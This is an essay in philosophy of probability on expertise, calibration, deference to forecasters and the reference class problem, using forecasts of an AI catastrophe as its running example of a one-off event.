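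Tang, again following Alston, answers by looking at the psychological mechanism that produced the credence. If Ida would trust anything her biology teacher says about Darwin, the similar cases include all such claims, whatever the teacher's tone of voice. They exclude her father's claims if she would respond to those differently. This answer assumes that a definite mechanism produced her credence, an assumption Alston did not fully defend. It seems more plausible for Ida than for a forecaster who weighs dozens of considerations over several weeks.

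Beddor considers interpreting "relevantly similar" situations as either those close to the actual one or those in which conditions are normal for forming opinions. The two interpretations can lead to opposite conclusions about reliability. Suppose a statistics office has secretly begun to falsify its figures, and an economist who relies on them makes bad forecasts. The economist's credences are unreliable in nearby situations, where the figures are also false, but might be very reliable in normal conditions, where the figures would be true. Beddor does not choose between the interpretations.

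Beddor also mentions a version that gives some situations more weight than others, so that the most reliable prior is the one that matches the weights exactly. A disagreement about which priors are justified then becomes a disagreement about which weights to use. The theory still rules out certainty that the moon is made of cheese, because no plausible choice of situations supports it. But if two sensible people have priors of 0.03 and 0.10, the theory doesn't determine which prior is more reliable until someone has chosen the situations or their weights.

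This choice gets harder as the grounds include more evidence. A meteorologist who considers only the month can compare today with thousands of other days. Fewer of those days also had the same air pressure, wind and satellite images, and a complete description of the evidence might fit no day except today. To find a frequency, the meteorologist has to leave out some details, and the frequency may depend on which ones.

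## The expert as someone whose credences one should adopt

One approach defines an expert as someone whose credences a listener should adopt on learning them. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, can ask what her credence in rain should be once she has heard the forecast, without having to work out which days count as similar to today.

Haim Gaifman made the idea precise in 1988. Let C be the listener's credences before she hears from the expert. The expert's credences are an expert function for her, on a proposition q, if for every number x that she thinks the expert might give,

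C(q | the expert's credence in q is x) = x

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives the example of a local weather forecaster. Given that the forecaster's credence in rain is 60 percent, Elga's is 60 percent too. Deferring in this way also restricts a listener's credence before she hears the forecast. If she thinks the forecast is equally likely to be 20 or 60 percent, her present credence must be the average, 40 percent.

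The condition resembles calibration, because the listener expects rain on 60 percent of the days when the forecaster says 60 percent. But the condition describes the listener's expectations, which depend on everything else she knows and may be wrong.

### More information or better judgment

Ned Hall distinguished two main reasons to defer to someone in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004). A database expert has information that the listener lacks, and an analyst expert is better at judging what the information supports. A nurse who has just read a patient's blood results is a database expert for a senior doctor who hasn't seen them. When the patient brings the doctor the complete file, the doctor is an analyst expert for the patient, who has the same information but can't interpret it.

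Elga's forecaster is normally well informed and good at reasoning from her evidence. If she is drunk, she may have all the satellite data and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. She may also reason perfectly but lack an important fact. In Elga's example, she doesn't know that someone has secretly been seeding the clouds to make it rain, and she gives rain only a 5 percent chance.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated even though someone with more evidence shouldn't adopt her credence. Suppose she has said 5 percent on 1,000 days and it rained on 50 of them, so she is perfectly calibrated. The clouds had been seeded on 10 of those days, and it rained on 6 of the 10. If she says 5 percent again today, someone who knows the clouds have been seeded should have a credence of about 0.6 in rain, while a neighbor who knows nothing about the seeding should stay at 0.05.

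Elga's solution is to ask what the forecaster would think if she had the extra information. The listener should adopt the forecaster's credence in rain conditional on X, where X is what the listener knows and the forecaster doesn't. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru. The method requires the listener to know the forecaster's conditional credence, which a published figure of 5 percent doesn't provide.

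Elga thinks complete deference of either kind is rarely reasonable. If a trusted forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, listeners should conclude that something had gone wrong with her.

### Correcting an expert's numbers

A forecaster can fail Gaifman's condition and still be very useful. Suppose an epidemiologist estimated the chance that each of 1,000 animal viruses would cause a human outbreak within a year. Of the 200 viruses she gave a 10 percent chance, 6 caused outbreaks. Of the other 800, which she gave a 1 percent chance, 2 did. A listener who expects this pattern to continue should adopt a credence of 3 percent when she says "10 percent" and 0.25 percent when she says "1 percent". These corrected credences are an expert function for the listener, but the epidemiologist's own are not.

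The table shows what the correction would have been worth to a government that could prevent any outbreak by paying some fraction of the damage it would do. The entries are total losses, including the cost of precautions, in units of the damage from one outbreak.

| Cost of each precaution | Use only the base rate (0.8%) | Take her numbers literally | Correct her numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 3 |
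| 2% | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 8 | 12 | 8 |

When a precaution costs 5 percent as much as an outbreak, her 10 percent ratings lead the government to spend as much as 10 outbreaks would cost to prevent 6, so it would do better to ignore her. With the correction, it never does worse than it would without her, and it does better at the two lower costs.

The correction is uncertain because it depends on six outbreaks. If the outbreaks were independent, a true frequency anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent would fit that record reasonably well. The correction also assumes she keeps making the same mistake. If she studies her record and starts saying 3 percent, a government that still divides her numbers by three will underestimate the danger.

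### Letting the expert decide

Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose a weaker test of deference than matching the expert's number. A listener defers to an expert if, for any decision, she would rather have it made using the expert's credences than her own present ones. The decision still uses the listener's values, so it doesn't matter whether the expert wants the same things.

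The online essay *Local Trust* illustrates the difference with a forecaster called Alice. Before hearing from her, the listener has a credence of 0.4 in rain and the following expectations.

| Alice's credence in rain | Probability that she has it | Listener's credence after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 2/5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

Alice's credences are not an expert function for the listener, who would move only to 0.70 on learning that Alice's credence is 0.75. But suppose someone offers the listener a ticket that costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. With her own credence of 0.4, she would refuse. Alice would buy it if her credence were 0.75 or 1. By the listener's estimate, buying loses 2 cents on average in the first case and gains 28 cents in the second. Weighted by how often each case happens, letting Alice decide gains about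 1.2 cents. The listener would gain more, about 1.9 cents, if she could hear Alice's credence first and buy only when it was 1.

The same holds at every price, because the listener's expectations meet two conditions for every number t:

C(rain | Alice's credence is at least t) ≥ t

C(rain | Alice's credence is at most t) ≤ t

Suppose the ticket costs t. If the listener would have refused it, letting Alice decide means buying it when Alice's credence is at least t, and by the first condition the listener doesn't expect to lose by buying in those cases. If the listener would have bought it, letting Alice decide means refusing it when Alice's credence is below t, and by the second condition the listener doesn't expect to gain by buying in those cases.

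By Schervish's theorem, a proper score, which measures accuracy, is a weighted total of avoidable losses over all such thresholds. A listener who expects Alice to do at least as well as she does at every threshold therefore also expects Alice to score at least as well under every proper rule. The listener's expected Brier score is 0.24 for her own credence of 0.4 and about 0.146 for Alice's.

The main theorem of *Deference Done Better* extends this result from one proposition to all of a person's opinions. It covers estimates of any quantity, such as inches of rain or the profit from an investment, and treats a credence as an estimate of a truth-value. The following three conditions are equivalent:

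1. For every quantity X and number t, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, the listener's estimate of X is at least t.
2. For every decision with finitely many options, the listener expects the choice recommended by the expert's credences to be at least as good as any option she could pick now.
3. For every quantity and every strictly proper measure of the accuracy of estimates, the listener expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as her own, and equally accurate only if she is certain that the two estimates are the same.

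Dorst and colleagues call the first condition Total Trust. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possibilities, that the expert has one precise and coherent set of credences in each of them, and that the listener's own credences are coherent and known to her. It also assumes that the accuracy measures satisfy a continuity condition.

The theorem needs every strictly proper measure, because a better expected Brier score isn't enough. In a case adapted from the paper, a homeowner thinks a damp wall has a 0.4 chance of coming from a leaking pipe, 0.1 from the roof and 0.5 from condensation. If the cause is either kind of leak, a surveyor will give the pipe 0.9 and the roof 0.1. If it is condensation, the surveyor will share the homeowner's credences. The homeowner expects the surveyor's Brier score on the pipe to be better than her own, 0.165 against 0.24. But on learning that the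 surveyor gives the pipe 0.9, she should raise her own credence only to 0.8. She therefore wouldn't want the surveyor to accept a bet on the pipe at a price of 0.85.

Trusting the expert about each proposition separately also isn't enough. Dorst and colleagues describe someone who gives three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and who trusts an expert about every proposition, even conditionally on others. A bet pays 29 in the first possibility and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The expert would accept it whichever possibility is true, but this person expects it to lose 0.26. The bet's expected value depends on a particular weighted sum of the three credences, which conditions on single propositions don't cover.

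### Experts who doubt their own expertise

Dorst and colleagues developed the weaker test mainly for experts who aren't sure that they are the expert. Suppose either Ines or Jon, two economists, is the better judge of inflation, and a listener gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. If Ines is the better judge, she is 90 percent confident that she is, and if Jon is, he is 80 percent confident that he is.

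The listener cannot adopt the better judge's credences exactly. If she learns that the better judge has credence 0.9 that Ines is the better judge, she can work out that this is true, so her own credence should be 1. But whichever economist is the better judge, that person's credence is closer to the truth than the listener's 0.5, so she should still prefer to let that person decide. Total Trust therefore holds in this case, although full deference fails.

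An older proposal avoids the problem by having the listener adopt the credences the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues object that this permits deference to people who are certain to be wrong. Suppose that whichever of Ines and Jon is the better judge has only 0.2 credence in being so. The better judge would then always bet on the wrong person. Yet each would become certain of the truth on learning who the better judge was, so the older rule would be satisfied. The objection seems decisive against treating that rule as a full account of deference. In *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, Levinstein (2023) uses accuracy to defend a similar trust principle for objective chances, which on some theories can also assign a probability below 1 to being the true chances.

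### Expert for whom, and about what

On the deference view, expertise depends on both the person deferring and the subject. The weather forecaster is an expert for the neighbor but not for the person who seeded the clouds, although her record is the same for both. *Local Trust* points out that if the National Weather Service began forecasting what Nvidia's share price will be in ten years, people should probably ignore those forecasts and keep using the ones about rain. For a restricted subject, Dorst and colleagues prove that anyone willing to let the expert make all the decisions that depend on that subject also trusts the expert about it, but they only conjecture the converse.

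Reliabilist standards don't vary in this way. Goldman's experts have to know more than most people, so their status depends on the population, but not on which member of it wants advice. Eder and Brössel report Watson's objection that status shouldn't depend even on the population, since specialists wouldn't stop being experts if all the laypeople disappeared. The two views differ sharply over two specialists who have the same evidence and reason in the same way. Both may have excellent scores, but neither can learn anything from the other's credence.

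A more serious limitation of the deference view as an account of expertise is that a man convinced that his astrologer is nearly always right can satisfy all three conditions of the theorem. He expects her credences to be more accurate than his, and would gladly let her choose his investments. The theorem shows that his attitudes fit together, but not that the astrologer knows anything. As one of the replies under *Local Trust* explains, whether the conditions hold depends on how the listener reacts to the forecaster's credences, and the forecaster's actual calibration doesn't settle it.

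A reliabilist can criticize the man because the astrologer's actual calibration and accuracy are poor, whatever he expects them to be. But a listener can't decide what to believe from a forecaster's good score alone, as the cloud-seeding case shows. The two approaches work better together because the record is evidence about what to expect from a forecaster, which a listener then has to combine with what she knows about the question.

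### Forecasts of 1 and 10 percent

Suppose Nora gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 1 percent and Felix gives it 10 percent. Both are well informed, and a listener would like to defer to both. Once she hears their numbers, she can't adopt both, because her credence can't be 1 percent and 10 percent at once.

Someone who consults two experts can sometimes coherently treat each as an expert function until she hears from the other. DeGroot's two experts, who each said only 1/4 or 3/4, were both calibrated, so someone who had heard just one of them could adopt that expert's number. But hearing both settled whether the event would happen, so compromise was the wrong response to a disagreement.

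Gallow proves in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters* that a listener can't both defer to each of two forecasters separately and take a weighted average when they disagree, unless she is certain that they won't. The proof is short if the forecasters, Nora and Felix, can each say only 1 or 10 percent. Suppose the listener has heard only that Nora says 1 percent. If Felix also says 1 percent, the listener's credence will be 1 percent, and if he says 10 percent, it will be between 1 and 10 percent. Her present credence must be an average of these two possible credences, so it is above Nora's 1 percent if she thinks there is any chance that Felix says 10. By the same reasoning, she can match a 10 percent forecast from Nora only if she is certain that Felix agrees.

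For forecasts of any size, let A and B be the two forecasts. Matching each forecast while averaging disagreements requires the listener to expect B to equal a, on average, whenever A is a, and to expect A to equal b, on average, whenever B is b. It follows that E[AB] = E[A²] = E[B²], and so

E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0

A squared difference can't be negative, so its average is zero only if the forecasts are certain to agree.

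Gallow suggests two ways out. The listener can rank the forecasters and follow only the higher one when they disagree, or she can stop deferring to either of them individually, which amounts to correcting both sets of numbers. Suppose she would average forecasts of 1 and 10 percent, and thinks that Felix is equally likely to say either after Nora has said 1. Then Nora's forecast alone should move her to 3.25 percent, the average of 1 and 5.5. Even the weaker kind of trust in Nora fails here. If a precaution costs 2 percent of the damage from a catastrophe, Nora would reject it when she says 1 percent, but the listener would want to take it.

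Whether splitting the difference is right depends on why the forecasters disagree. If Felix has seen all of Nora's evidence, plus alarming test results that she hasn't seen, he is a database expert relative to her, and the listener has good reason to follow him. If they have separate evidence, the right probability can be higher than both forecasts. Suppose a catastrophe had a probability of 0.5 percent before either forecaster saw any evidence, and their evidence is independent given whether the catastrophe will occur. Nora's evidence roughly doubles the odds and Felix's multiplies them by about 22, so together they raise the probability to about 18 percent.

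If Nora and Felix have read the same papers and heard each other's arguments, neither has more information, so the listener has to decide which of them is the better analyst. Elga offers no general method for deciding this, and says the question is as broad as asking when evidence supports a hypothesis. The listener can't tell from the forecasts of 1 percent and 10 percent, because either could come from a good analyst while the other came from weighing the evidence badly.

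## Hypothetical calibration for a one-off event

There is no record of how Felix's earlier forecasts of AI catastrophe turned out, because the event will happen once or never. A listener therefore can't use such a record to check whether his 10 percent came from good judgment. If his credence is reliable, something other than a record of similar events must make it so.

Van Fraassen's weather forecaster was perfectly calibrated over a year. Tang imagines a counterpart who makes one forecast and then dies. With only one forecast, the observed frequency is either 0 or 1, so she isn't calibrated. Yet her forecast seems just as justified as the same forecast from the forecaster who lived. Tang suggests that defenders of calibration could call her potentially calibrated, because she would have been calibrated if she had lived and kept forecasting in the same way.

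Hypothetical calibration is the calibration a process would show over a run of similar cases that doesn't actually occur. This is a stricter standard than van Fraassen's test of rationality, which requires only that credences could be calibrated in some possible course of events. All coherent credences pass that test. Felix's 10 percent passes, but 0.1 percent and 90 percent would pass too.

We can often estimate the dead forecaster's hypothetical calibration. Anyone who knows her method can apply it to the days after her death and compare the resulting forecasts with the rain that fell. Only her forecasts are hypothetical, whereas in Felix's case the events are hypothetical too, because he can learn only once whether AI has caused a catastrophe by 2100, however long he lives.

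### Four standards for Felix's 10 percent

The simplest standard is Felix's own track record. His credence passes if about a tenth of all the propositions he has given 10 percent are true. If the catastrophe is the only such proposition, the share of true ones is 0 or 1, and he fails whether or not it happens. Suppose instead that he has given 10 percent to 200 other propositions, of which 20 were true. The share will then be 20/201 (9.95 percent) without a catastrophe and 21/201 (10.4 percent) with one, so he passes either way. If Felix also has long, well-calibrated records at 1 percent and 90 percent, he could have given the catastrophe either of those numbers and still passed.

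Dunn judges a process by its calibration across actual and nearby situations. *What is justified credence?* treats each credence the process gives to a proposition, at a given time in a given possible situation, as a separate output. If Felix's process produces only credences about AI catastrophe, his 10 percent is reliable when a catastrophe happens in about a tenth of the nearby situations where he says 10 percent. If the process also produces credences about pandemics and wars, those count too, and good calibration on them could hide a large error about AI.

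On Tang's standard, a credence must match the objective probability given its ground, and Tang interprets this probability as a hypothetical frequency. Felix meets this standard if predictions like his, based on evidence like his, would come true about a tenth of the time. These cases must share his evidence but can differ in facts he doesn't know.

Beddor's standard is average accuracy across relevantly similar situations. The best credence in a catastrophe equals the share of those situations in which one happens, so Felix's 10 percent is the best possible if that share is 10 percent.

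### When every similar situation has the same outcome

On the accuracy standard, a credence between 0 and 1 can be best only if some similar situations contain a catastrophe and others don't, but they may all turn out the same way. Suppose the outcome depends almost entirely on how hard it is to control advanced AI, and that small accidents of history would not change this. If control is easy enough, none of the similar situations contains a catastrophe. A credence of x then has an average Brier score of x² (lower is better), which is 0.01 for Felix, 0.0001 for Nora, who says 1 percent, and 0 for someone who rules out a catastrophe. If control is too hard, all of them contain one, and the average score is (1 − x)², which is 0.81 for Felix, 0.98 for Nora and 0 for someone who is certain of disaster.

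As Beddor explains, when a proposition has the same truth-value in every similar situation, a credence's average accuracy equals its accuracy in any one of them. The best credence is therefore 0 or 1 under every strictly proper scoring rule.

The result can seem wrong even in familiar cases. In 2011 Barack Obama said that the decision to raid a house in Pakistan had been "a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say definitely that Osama bin Laden was there. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks whether the outcome justified that number. Bin Laden was living in the house, and presumably would have been in almost all nearby situations, so the best credence on the accuracy standard was close to 1. But someone who had been certain on the same evidence would seem less reasonable than Obama.

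Beddor's restriction to processes that always respond to the same evidence in the same way doesn't solve the problem. A process can meet the restriction by giving the catastrophe a credence of 0 regardless of the evidence. New evidence doesn't help either, because the ideal prior would already be 0 or 1 and conditionalization would never change it.

Beddor could reply that people only have to be as accurate as they can, so Felix's 10 percent might be justified if he can't do better. But it isn't clear what he is unable to do. He could easily adopt a credence of 0, but he has no way of knowing that it would be more accurate than a credence of 1.

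Another reply is to include situations where AI is harder or easier to control than it actually is. The best credence can then lie between 0 and 1, but its value depends on how many situations of each kind we include.

The other three standards handle a fixed outcome differently. The table supposes that no nearby situation contains a catastrophe.

| Standard | Verdict on Felix's 10 percent |
|---|---|
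| Track record | Depends on his other 10 percent forecasts |
| Process that covers only AI catastrophe | Unreliable, because no catastrophe happens when he says 10 percent |
| Grounds | Reliable if similar predictions on similar evidence would come true a tenth of the time |
| Average accuracy | Less accurate than 1 percent or 0 |

The grounds standard fits the bin Laden case best. Intelligence officers have often had evidence of about that strength, and have been right in some cases and wrong in others. This gives the hypothetical frequency some basis in actual cases. Felix's evidence about AI has no comparable history, so on this standard, whether his credence is calibrated depends much more on cases that never happen.

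### Frequencies in runs that never happen

If a probability is the frequency of an event among actual cases, an event with only one case has a probability of 0 or 1. Some frequentists avoid this by defining probability as the frequency the event would approach if the cases continued forever. Alan Hájek published fifteen arguments against this view in 2009. In *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, Steeger (2022) adapts these arguments in defending a different kind of frequentism.

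One of Hájek's arguments is that a limiting frequency depends on the order of the cases. If every tenth history in an endless series of possible histories contains an AI catastrophe, the frequency of catastrophes approaches 0.1. But the series contains infinitely many histories with a catastrophe and infinitely many without, so we could rearrange the same histories to alternate between the two kinds, and the frequency would approach 0.5. Unlike coin tosses, which are ordered in time, alternative histories of the same century have no natural order.

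Hájek also argues that no fact settles what would happen in a run of this kind. Suppose the rest of the century happened 1,000 times. If each history has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, independently of the others, there would probably be between 80 and 120 catastrophes, but nothing makes it true that there would be exactly 100, or even that the number would fall in that range. If the outcome doesn't depend on chance, and every history starts from the same conditions, the number would be 0 or 1,000.

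A defender can reply that a long enough run would almost certainly have a frequency very close to 10 percent. That is true if the chance is 10 percent, but the defender is then using the chance to establish the frequency, so the frequency can't explain what the chance is. The defender could instead accept chances as basic and require Felix's credences to match them. But then the imaginary run is unnecessary, and in a deterministic world the only chances might be 0 and 1.

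Dawid is even less sympathetic. He calls the idea that a probability about the weather on a particular day is an average over repetitions of the whole history of the Earth's weather "closer to science fiction than to real science". We can observe only one universe, so we can't use the other repetitions to check a forecast. But he thinks they can help people picture a probability. In a survey he describes, a young woman in Athens explained a 30 percent chance of rain by saying that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

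Steeger defends frequentism by treating the infinite limit as an approximation. As a sphere grows, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches zero, so zero is a good approximation of the ratio for a very large sphere, even though no infinite sphere exists. Similarly, a probability of 0.5 approximates the share of heads in actual long series of coin tosses, and we don't have to say what an infinite series would be like.

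The proposal answers the argument about order, because a finite set of tosses has the same share of heads in any order. But it works only where people observe roughly stable frequencies in repeated trials. Steeger doesn't extend it to someone's confidence that it will rain tomorrow, and it helps even less with AI catastrophe, where there are no actual frequencies for the limit to approximate.

Even a run with a definite frequency may not give the right credence for its first case. Dawid describes a student, Karl, whose confidence rises when he passes an exam and falls when he fails. Dawid models this with an urn containing one red ball, for success, and one green ball, for failure. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red draws settles down to a number that could be anything from 0 to 1, depending largely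 on luck in the early draws. Even if that number turns out to be 0.9, the right credence in red on the first draw was 0.5.

Dangers can change with experience too. If a catastrophe led people to handle AI much more carefully, the frequency of catastrophe in a long run of similar dangers would be lower than the probability of the first one. To avoid this, we would have to imagine that nobody in each case learned from the others. Repeating the same century from the beginning meets this condition, but it is also the kind of run whose results are hardest to predict.

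### The reference class problem

A forecaster could instead use the frequency in a group of actual cases, but every case belongs to many groups. Philosophers call choosing among them the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein 2022) describes an insurer who wants to know the probability that Alice will die in the next 12 months. The insurer could use the death rate for women of her age, for women of her age with high blood pressure, or for a group that also matches her weight, job and vaccinations. Each choice may give a different probability.

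More data wouldn't always settle the matter. Suppose Karl is about to take a statistics exam, and his confidence no longer depends on earlier results. He fails 10 percent of his exams, and 40 percent of students fail this one. Someone who knew only one of these frequencies could reasonably use it as their credence that Karl will fail. Someone who knows both has to combine Karl's ability with the difficulty of the exam, and Dawid says how to do this is far from obvious.

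Felix has the same problem with less data. If he counts AI as another new technology, the frequency with which such technologies have caused human extinction is 0. If he counts it as the arrival of a much more capable rival, he might look at how often other species died out when humans arrived, and get a far higher frequency. Both comparisons are relevant, but neither is close enough to settle the question.

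The problem also affects people who compare risk scores between groups. Suppose 30 percent of the men with a certain score commit another crime, and 30 percent of the women with that score do too. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that we need an argument that men and women are the relevant groups before we can conclude that the score means the same for everyone, so that any person who receives it has a 30 percent probability of reoffending. If we divided the same people by age, the frequencies might be 50 percent for the young and 10 percent for the old.

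Hájek argued in 2007 that every account of probability faces some version of the reference class problem. The classical theory, for example, defines a probability as the share of equally possible outcomes in which an event happens. If we toss two coins, we could list the outcomes as no heads, one head and two heads, which gives two heads a probability of 1/3. If we list heads and tails separately for each coin, there are four outcomes and the probability is 1/4. A theory that treats probability as a tendency of a physical set-up must specify which features belong to the set-up. Bayesians don't need a reference class to have a credence, but as Roth and colleagues note, they face a similar problem when they choose their priors.

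Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. Karl's probability of failing is 10 percent given his own record and 40 percent given the exam's record. These probabilities don't conflict, because they are conditional on different information. This seems right, but it doesn't show Felix which information to condition on. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs a probability given everything it knows, and no other case matches all of that information.

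If the frequency settled down as we added more details, its final value could count as the true probability for the individual. Dawid calls this value the "deep" risk and doubts that it exists. There is little evidence that frequencies settle down like this, and such evidence would be hard to collect because adding details eventually leaves only one person in the group. For a coin toss, enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the table might make the probability 0 or 1.

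### What statisticians have proved about individual probabilities

Dawid also tries reasoning in the opposite direction, from individual probabilities to group frequencies. He supposes that a forecaster has already given each case a probability and asks what the frequencies must then be like. For example, he requires a weather forecaster to be calibrated in the long run on every set of days that someone could select using only her information. He had used the same test in his theorem about coherent forecasters.

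Dawid shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both meet this condition, the difference between their forecasts must shrink towards zero. If one forecaster's probability kept exceeding the other's by more than 5 percentage points, we could use their shared information to select the days when this happened. The frequency of rain on those days would have to match both forecasters' average probabilities, which is impossible because those averages differ.

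This result also explains how a forecast between 0 and 1 can be right even if the outcome is already fixed. The right forecast depends on the information available. A better-informed forecaster might give different probabilities on the days when a less-informed one says 40 percent, but in the long run the better-informed forecasts for those days must average 40 percent. Someone who knew enough to foresee every outcome would say only 0 or 1, but 40 percent can still be right given what the less-informed forecaster knows.

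But the theorem holds only for an infinite sequence of cases. Changing a finite number of forecasts has no effect on long-run calibration. If the AI catastrophe were one question in the sequence, a forecaster could give it 1, 10 or 90 percent and still pass every test. Dawid therefore concludes that the approach can't determine a definitive probability for any single case. He thinks there are "no such things" as objective individual risks, so we shouldn't judge forecasters by how well they estimate them.

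Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, use a different test, which they adapted from cryptography. As *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains, the basic version starts by drawing a person at random from a population. A test then receives a description of the person and an outcome, which is either the real one or one simulated with the model's probability for that person. The test accepts or rejects the pair. The model passes if, for every test d in a chosen collection,

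|P(d accepts the real outcome) − P(d accepts the simulated outcome)| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. Stricter versions give the tests more access to the model itself. Dwork and colleagues prove that some of the stricter versions are computationally hard to satisfy. They see this as a reason to let auditors put their own questions to a risk-prediction program instead of showing them only its past predictions.

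The probabilities in this definition are averages over many people. We could write the same condition for a population containing only the AI catastrophe, but we couldn't check it. If no catastrophe happens, a simulation would produce the same outcome 90 percent of the time with Felix's probability and 99 percent with Nora's. With 100 independent, equally probable dangers, it would be much easier to choose between 1 and 10 percent. If we chose 10 percent when at least four of them happened and 1 percent otherwise, we would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time, whichever number was right.

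Testing one forecaster in isolation has another limit. Roth and colleagues report Alvaro Sandroni's proof that if a test always passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, someone who knows nothing can also pass it, whatever happens. Comparing two forecasters can avoid this problem, because when they give different probabilities to the same cases, they can't both be right.

Roth and colleagues use such comparisons to make two models agree. Suppose the models differ by more than ε on a share α of the cases. One of them must give the higher forecasts in at least half of those cases. Within that group, the models' average forecasts differ by more than ε, so at least one average is ε/2 or more away from the actual frequency. Shifting that model's forecasts to correct the average lowers its Brier score by at least

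(α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8

The comparison can then start again with the corrected model. A Brier score can't fall below 0, so the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when the models nearly agree on nearly all cases.

Suppose two hospital models agree about 9,000 of 10,000 patients. For the other 1,000, one model gives each patient a 1 percent chance of a complication and the other gives 10 percent. If 60 of the 1,000 have a complication, we should change both models' estimates for that group to 6 percent, which makes the models agree and makes both more accurate. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension that also makes the models agree on the best decision for each person.

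This works because the group is large. Among 1,000 patients with a 6 percent risk, luck typically changes the observed frequency by less than 1 percentage point. In a group of one, the frequency is either 0 or 100 percent, so the same correction would make the models agree only by setting both forecasts to match that patient's outcome.

Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees agreement but not truth. Suppose every day has a 50 percent chance of rain. The record of rain would look the same if God had chosen half the days at random in advance and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the others. But if a forecaster appeared who could predict the wet days, everyone who had been saying 50 percent would have to admit that their model could be improved.

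Roth and colleagues also consider a man called Kasey. After reconciliation, two models might agree to within 1 percentage point about 99 percent of people, but Kasey may be one of the remaining 1 percent. They accept that they can say nothing about his true probability. They reply that there are few people like him, so an institution can refer these cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. The dispute between Nora and Felix is about a single event, not a rare exception among many cases, and they are already the experts to whom an institution would turn.

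Roth and colleagues say that their guarantee would be just as strong if each description recorded the position of every molecule in a person's body. This is their reply to the possible objection that the method covers only incomplete descriptions of people, since nobody observes the same individual twice. It is a good reply for insurance and medicine, where there are always more people to observe, but a more detailed description of the AI catastrophe would not provide a second one to observe.

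### What one outcome can show

A single outcome still provides some evidence. Felix gave a catastrophe a probability of 0.10 and Nora gave it 0.01, so if one happens, the outcome favors his number by 10 to 1. If none happens, the outcome favors her number by 0.99 to 0.90, or only 1.1 to 1.

| Forecasts compared | If a catastrophe happens | If none happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 0.1% | Favors 10% by 100 to 1 | Favors 0.1% by 1.11 to 1 |
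| 10% and 1% | Favors 10% by 10 to 1 | Favors 1% by 1.1 to 1 |
| 10% and 50% | Favors 50% by 5 to 1 | Favors 10% by 1.8 to 1 |

Suppose a listener thinks that either Felix's or Nora's number is right and starts with a credence of 0.5 in each. A catastrophe would raise her credence in Felix's number to 0.91, while a century without one would raise her credence in Nora's only to 0.52. Both forecasters think a century without a catastrophe is much more likely, so both should expect the century to do little to settle their disagreement. If they disagreed in the same way about many independent catastrophes, 25 in a row would have to not occur before the record favored Nora by 10 to 1.

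A single outcome also never supports a moderate credence over both extremes. A catastrophe would favor someone who was certain of it over Felix by 10 to 1, and its absence would slightly favor someone who had ruled it out over Nora. The same difficulty makes 0 or 1 the best credence when every similar situation turns out the same way.

Some researchers have tried to attach a margin of error to a single prediction. Dawid discusses an example from Hart and colleagues about a card game that the player wins 75 percent of the time. They calculated that the player could expect to win between 66 and 82 percent of 100 deals. The same formula gave a range of 12 to 99 percent for one deal. Dawid objects that the success rate on one deal can only be 0 or 100 percent, so such a range doesn't describe it usefully. A range of 2 to 30 percent around Felix's forecast could describe his uncertainty about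 the right number, but a single outcome couldn't show whether the range was correct.

If the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to count it in Felix's favor. Every record that people ever examine will show that humanity has survived so far, however large the danger was. Survival still seems to be some evidence for Nora, though one could argue that it isn't, because anyone who checks is bound to find it. Similarly, a patient who wakes up after an operation couldn't have discovered that it was fatal, but waking up is still some evidence that the operation was less dangerous than the patient had feared.

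Extinction also complicates the common view that a person's probability is the odds at which they would bet, since nobody could collect the winnings. The bettors can partly avoid this problem by paying in advance. Ignoring interest, someone who gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 10 percent should be willing to borrow $90 now and promise that they or their heirs will repay $100 in 2100 if humanity survives. Nora should be willing to lend the money, since she expects to get back $99 on average. The loan would show that both are sincere about their probabilities, but its repayment would favor Nora's probability over the borrower's by only 1.1 to 1.

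## The inference from many small questions to one large one

Felix has no record on AI catastrophes, but he could have a long one on elections, wars and new technologies. People often count such a record in favor of a forecaster's opinions about AI. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) says it would be wrong to dismiss the view that superintelligence is imminent, partly because people with "impressive forecasting records" take it seriously.

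To justify trust in Felix's 10 percent, the argument needs three premises:

1. Felix is calibrated on a class of questions whose answers are now known.
2. The process behind those forecasts also produced his credence of 0.10 in an AI catastrophe by 2100.
3. That process stays calibrated on questions like the one about AI catastrophe.

The argument concludes that Felix's credence of 0.10 deserves trust. Its third premise is that his calibration transfers, meaning that it carries over from one set of questions to another. This premise nearly states the conclusion, because if Felix's process is calibrated on questions like this one, his credence deserves trust even if he has never forecast an election. His record matters only as evidence for transfer.

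### What counts as the same process

The premise about Felix's record is the easiest to check. Suppose he has said 10 percent 200 times, and 20 of those events happened. Allowing for luck, the true frequency probably lies between 6 and 15 percent. Good records like this exist. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2024) cites studies in which people who often use probabilities are well calibrated. He adds that events to which superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments) give a 23 percent chance happen closer to 23 percent of the time than 20 percent.

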